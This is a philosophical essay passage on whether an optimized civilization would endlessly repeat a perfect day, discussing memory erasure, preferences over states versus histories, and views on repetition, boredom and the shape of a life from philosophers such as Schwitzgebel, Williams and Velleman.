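Suppose a civilization finds the best day it can have. People swim in a lake in the morning, spend the afternoon on work that absorbs them, and in the evening hear the first performance of a great symphony. The civilization then repeats this day forever. In one version, machines restore everything overnight, including people's brains, so everyone wakes up believing it is the first time. In the other version, the machines restore the lake, the food and the concert hall, but people keep their memories.

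### With and without memories

If the machines erase people's memories, the complete state at dawn is the same every day, so the civilization repeats a one-day cycle that nobody in it can notice.

If people keep their memories, the thousandth dawn is a different state from the first, because they remember 999 performances of the symphony. The full state doesn't recur as long as there is room for new memories. A reward defined on full states can therefore be lower on the thousandth day, so a best plan doesn't have to repeat the day.

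Suppose the perfect day is worth 10 the first time and loses 0.01 for each earlier run that people remember, while an ordinary, varied day is always worth 8. After 200 remembered runs, the perfect day is worth no more than an ordinary one, and the civilization switches to ordinary days.

This changes if the civilization can choose to forget. If erasing everyone's memory of the perfect day takes a day that is worth nothing, the plan with the best long-run average is to live the perfect day 44 times, erase the memories and start again, for an average of 9.57 a day. If erasing doesn't reduce the reward at all, the best plan is to do it every night. A taste for freshness doesn't protect the civilization from repetition, and can even give the planner a reason to erase memories, unless the reward also includes a penalty for forgetting.

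### How long is a state?

The length of a step determined whether the future of Yudkowsky's aliens counted as flat or looping, and it also affects whether that future seems bad.

If a state is an instant, a flat future is frozen. The violinists' bows stop on the strings, no neuron fires and nobody hears anything. Mogensen points out in *Welfare and felt duration* that we naturally think of pains and similar experiences as good or bad for us because of how they feel, so their effect on welfare seems to depend on how long they feel as if they last. A frozen instant has no felt duration, so it is presumably worth nothing to anyone. The civilization couldn't stay in an instant in which people are alive anyway, because a complete physical state includes how fast everything is moving, and that motion soon changes the state.

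The theorem holds whether a time step is a second, a day or a century. If each state is a whole day, the civilization's future is a fixed point. With steps of one second, the same future is a cycle of 86,400 steps. With steps of a century, most people would die before anything repeated.

The planner's choice of what to repeat also depends on how finely the reward divides time. Suppose every minute of the perfect day is worth 5, except the last minute of the symphony, which is worth 100. The day then averages 5.07 a minute. If the machines can return everyone to the start of that last minute in two minutes, during which nobody feels anything, repeating it averages 33.3 a minute, including the resets. The audience would enjoy it just as much each time, because their restored brains would contain memories of the whole day leading up to it.

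A planner that adds up the value of each minute would therefore abandon the perfect day and repeat its best minute. Anyone who thinks this future lacks something values the day as a whole, and so values a short history and not only the states in it.

### A reward that many states share

Most people who hope for a good future don't have one exact arrangement of the world in mind. Suppose the reward is 1 on any day when the world is flourishing and 0 on any other day. Suppose a thousand features of the world, such as the layout of a street or the tuning of an instrument, could each take two forms without affecting whether the world flourishes. Then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹, share the highest reward.

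If the civilization can move freely among these states, every path through them is optimal, so the theorem allows variety but does not guarantee it. The civilization could stay in one state forever, or visit a new one every day for far longer than the present age of the universe.

Whether the planner stays in one state depends on how it breaks ties. A planner that chooses at random among the best actions will wander, while one that takes the first best action on a list will stay put if "change nothing" comes first. A tiny difference in reward can also remove the ties. If any change reduces the total reward by a billionth of a day's reward, staying put is the only best plan. And if the designers replace the yes-or-no standard with a score to many decimal places, one state will probably score highest. A patient planner that can hold that state will go there and stay, even if nobody living in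 it could tell it from the others.

A small bonus for change would favour variety instead, but the civilization could collect it by alternating between two states. The agent in the Garden world similarly collected its variety bonus with a three-day loop.

### States or whole histories

The long-running dispute about whether preferences concern states of the world or whole histories often comes up in discussions of circular preferences. Suppose a traveller would rather be in Paris than London, in Rome than Paris, and in London than Rome, and pays a fare for each move. If the traveller cares only about being in the right city, this looks like a mistake, because after three fares the traveller is back in London with less money. But it may not be one if the traveller cares about the whole journey, since some people like travelling. The standard axioms of expected utility are compatible with both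 descriptions, because they apply to any set of outcomes, whether those are states or histories.

People seem to care about histories. Someone can rationally want it to be summer today without wanting it to be summer every day. But nobody ever chooses between two complete histories of the universe, and few people immediately feel which one they would prefer. They would have to work it out from their preferences about particular events.

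A more serious problem is that allowing preferences over histories rules out almost no behaviour. For any behaviour, we can assign a value of 1 to the history it produces and 0 to every other history, and the behaviour then maximizes value. By this standard, a civilization that repeats its perfect day and one that burns down its concert hall are both maximizers.

If we limit what the preferences can depend on, the theory again rules out some behavior. Suppose only the state on some final day matters, and the civilization can move from any state to any other overnight. If it always stays where it is, it chooses state A over state B when it starts in A, and B over A when it starts in B. This can be optimal only if all the states are equally good.

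In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz argues for assigning utility to whole sequences. A chess player may care about more than winning, and may, for example, enjoy a novel position on move 23. Schwarz thinks that giving each stage of the game its own utility and adding these up goes wrong when a choice affects the number of stages. Eleven stages worth 1 each add up to more than a single stage worth 10. Subtracting 2 from every stage shouldn't matter if only differences in utility are meaningful, but it reverses the ranking, because the eleven stages then total −11 and the single stage is worth 8.

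Averaging avoids this problem but has others. A life of six stages worth 10 each has a higher average if we add one miserable stage worth −5 than if we add three tolerable stages worth 3 each. Schwarz concludes that the utility of a sequence should measure how much the agent prefers it to other sequences, and that it need not break down into utilities for each stage.

Subtracting 2 from every day's reward causes no problem for our civilization as long as all its plans last forever, because it lowers every plan's discounted total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It would matter if some plans made the civilization last longer than others. But the more basic point, that someone may prefer one sequence to another for reasons that no sum over its stages captures, also applies to endless plans.

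This creates a dilemma for the argument that an optimized future would repeat. The theorems apply if we assign value to states, but doing so may misdescribe what the civilization values. Assigning value to histories can describe its values accurately, but then being a maximizer no longer implies that the civilization will repeat anything.

The most useful cases are probably those where only part of the past matters. A civilization that wants a symphony every evening, with none repeated within 80 years, is like the diner who needed a year's rest from each dish. It can still end in a loop, but the loop must contain at least 29,200 different symphonies.

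### Whether the thousandth day is worth as much

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes four views about exact repetition in *duplicating universe* (2015). Suppose the perfect day is worth 10 the first time. On the *summative* view, a thousand runs are worth 10,000. On the *indifference* view, they are worth 10, because an exact repeat adds nothing. With *diminishing returns*, if each run is worth half as much as the one before, they are worth just under 20. On the fourth view, repetition lowers the value of every run, including the first, so it would be better to live the day once and stop.

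The summative view is most convincing when people don't remember the earlier repetitions. The audience is then as surprised and moved on the thousandth evening as on the first. It is hard to see why that evening should count for less because of 999 forgotten ones that took nothing from them.

Richard Kraut defends a view of this kind in a chapter called *Well-Being and Time*. He holds that the goods that make up well-being don't lose value over time, and that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. The story of a life matters only when it affects what someone experiences, which it can do if people remember everything. If they remember nothing, it can't, so on this view every perfect day counts in full.

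Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a demon who tells you that you will live your life again countless times, with nothing new in it. Sinhababu, in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, argues that strong emotions would be a reasonable response, because endless repetition makes a good life infinitely good and a bad one infinitely bad. Other scholars, including Ivan Soll and Kathleen Higgins, think we should be indifferent, because the repetition would make no difference to our present life. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because repetition might mean that there are more good concerts even though it doesn't make tonight's concert any better.

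Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, recommends celebrating the possibility that the universe repeats endlessly. He also warns against judging actions by their total consequences over an infinite future, because infinite good and infinite harm have no defined sum.

Near-copies are a problem for the indifference view. A reader of *duplicating universe* felt that exact repetition adds nothing but that a second world in which people act a little differently adds its full value, and noticed the sudden jump between the two. Suppose the machines move one grain of sand by the lake to a new place each night. No two days are then exactly alike, so if only exact copies lack value, every day counts in full. Schwitzgebel agrees that such a sharp line is a problem. Someone could avoid it by counting exact copies in full, or by discounting near-copies as well, which requires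 deciding how similar is too similar.

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, draws the line by how experiences feel. Bramble thinks only pleasure and pain matter to well-being, but argues that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime well-being if it introduces nothing qualitatively new. This is meant to explain why a man who spends his life enjoying himself in a pigsty isn't well off, however long he lives. On this view, moving a grain of sand wouldn't help our civilization, because nobody's pleasure would feel any different.

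One objection is that a familiar morning coffee or the scent of a favourite flower seems worth having again. Bramble replies that such pleasures often contain something new, such as different company, and that even exact repeats can refresh us and keep us going until the next new pleasure. Neither is true when the machines erase people's memories, because every pleasure after the first day is an exact repeat and no new ones are coming. An endless run of perfect days would then be worth no more to each person than a single day.

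The rule that exactly repeated pleasures add nothing is hard to apply to pain. If exactly repeated pains also add nothing, an eternity of the same terrible day is no worse than one such day, which is very hard to believe. If repeated pains do add something, we need to explain why repeated pleasures don't.

The additive view has its own difficult case. Kraut (2024) discusses J. M. E. McTaggart, who compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart concluded that the oyster-like life is better if it lasts long enough. Suppose our civilization has a fixed supply of energy, and an oyster-like day is worth a thousandth as much as the perfect day but uses only a millionth of the energy. A planner that adds up value without discounting counts the thousandth perfect day as equal to the first. By the same reasoning, it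 would give up perfect days altogether, because the energy for one could supply a million oyster-like days, which are worth a thousand times as much in total.

### Boredom and forgetting

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument against living forever in 1973, using a play about Elina Makropulos. She takes an elixir that keeps her biologically 37 for 300 years, finds her life empty, and refuses to take the elixir again. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) reconstructs the argument in terms of *categorical* desires, such as wanting to finish a novel, which give someone a reason to go on living. Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would satisfy or lose interest in all of them. The person would then either be bored or acquire desires so different that their earlier self would have no reason to want that future.

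Neither happens if people forget everything overnight, because they wake up with the same desires as the day before. Christopher Belshaw makes a similar point about ordinary forgetting. Someone gets bored with *Hamlet* on the twentieth viewing partly because they remember the first nineteen.

Roy Perrett thinks a life of endless forgetting would be meaningless, though not boring, because the person would keep losing track of their progress. Any goal would be either impossible to reach or already reached infinitely many times. A composer in our civilization might finish the same symphony every afternoon, but a project that takes two days would never get finished.

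Perhaps people could remember their deepest commitments and forget the rest. A reader's comment on *goldfish pool immortality* (2014), another of Schwitzgebel's posts, discusses this option. The commitments might become boring after 5,000 years, but if people forget those too, their lives may lose the continuity that a meaningful life requires.

If people keep all their memories, John Martin Fischer's reply to Williams is relevant. Fischer distinguishes pleasures that people want only once or a few times, such as climbing Everest, from repeatable ones, such as hearing a favourite song. Repeatable pleasures need not wear out if enough time passes between them. This doesn't do much to defend repeating the perfect day, because hearing the same symphony every evening leaves too little time in between. It better supports something like the rotation of ten songs discussed earlier, which is also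 a loop but a more varied one.

Shelly Kagan doubts that even new works would help forever, because after billions of paintings, another might be new but not in a way that still engages the viewer. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin reply that this isn't true of everything, and that it would be absurd to say a new close relationship adds nothing to someone's life because they have already had many.

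Whoever is right, boredom is an odd reason to fear an optimized future. If boredom makes a day worse, a reward that measures how good the day is will fall, and a maximizer will do something else or erase people's memories of earlier days. An objection to the future it chooses would have to be about something the people in it don't feel, such as the lack of progress that Perrett raises.

### A life that gets better

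David Velleman's 1991 essay *Well-Being and Time* objects to treating a life's value as the sum of the values of its stages. Suppose one life has five stages worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and another has the same stages in reverse. Both add up to 30, as does a life worth 6 at every stage. Velleman thinks most people would consider the rising life better than the falling one. If a life's value were a sum, this judgment couldn't even be reasonable.

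Velleman also points out that, on the additive view, every good year would permanently raise the lowest total a life could end with. But nobody reading about a happy childhood in a biography thinks of it as fifteen years of good that later misery would have to cancel out.

Later years don't simply count for more. Velleman imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in their thirties or in their fifties, and suspects that the politician wouldn't care which. They would care if the earlier success came just before a collapse and the later one completed a long climb. The connection between events also matters. Years of struggle are worthwhile if they lead to winning an election but pointless if the person wins the lottery and retires, even if both outcomes leave the person equally well off from then on. Velleman concludes that no formula can calculate the value of a life from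 the amounts of well-being in it, even one that accounts for their order.

*Narrative and Personal Good* (National Humanities Center, 2010) says that two events have a *narrative relation* when the second affects the meaning of the first. One perfect day can affect the meaning of another if people remember, but not if they forget everything, because then nothing carries over. For example, a couple who renew their vows every evening for thirty years have done something that a couple who renew them once have not, even if every evening is the same.

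Discounting makes order matter, but it favours the falling life, while Velleman favours the rising one. With γ = 0.9, the falling life is worth about 26.3 and the rising one about 22.9. We could instead reward improvement directly. Suppose the civilization can choose any level from 1 to 10 each day, and the day is worth that number, plus a bonus of 5 if the level is higher than the day before. The best plan is then to repeat levels 8, 9 and 10 forever, dropping back to 8 after each 10 so that the civilization can improve again. This plan averages 12.33 a day, compared with 10 for staying at the top.

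Dorsey (2015, *The Significance of a Life's Shape*) considers it plausible that lives are better when they slope upward, and asks what best explains this. If the slope itself is what matters, this loop should be a good future. Velleman can explain why that conclusion seems silly. On his view, the climbs don't redeem the drops before them, because the drops contribute nothing to the climbs.

But Velleman's argument is about individual lives, and a civilization can outlast its members. Suppose it repeats an 80-year history instead of a single day, with new people each time who grow up, struggle, succeed and die. Every life could then have as good a shape as a life can have, and nobody would live through anything twice. Someone who still thinks this future is bad has to say either that the civilization has its own story, which repetition spoils, or that a life is worth less if someone else has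 already lived one exactly like it.
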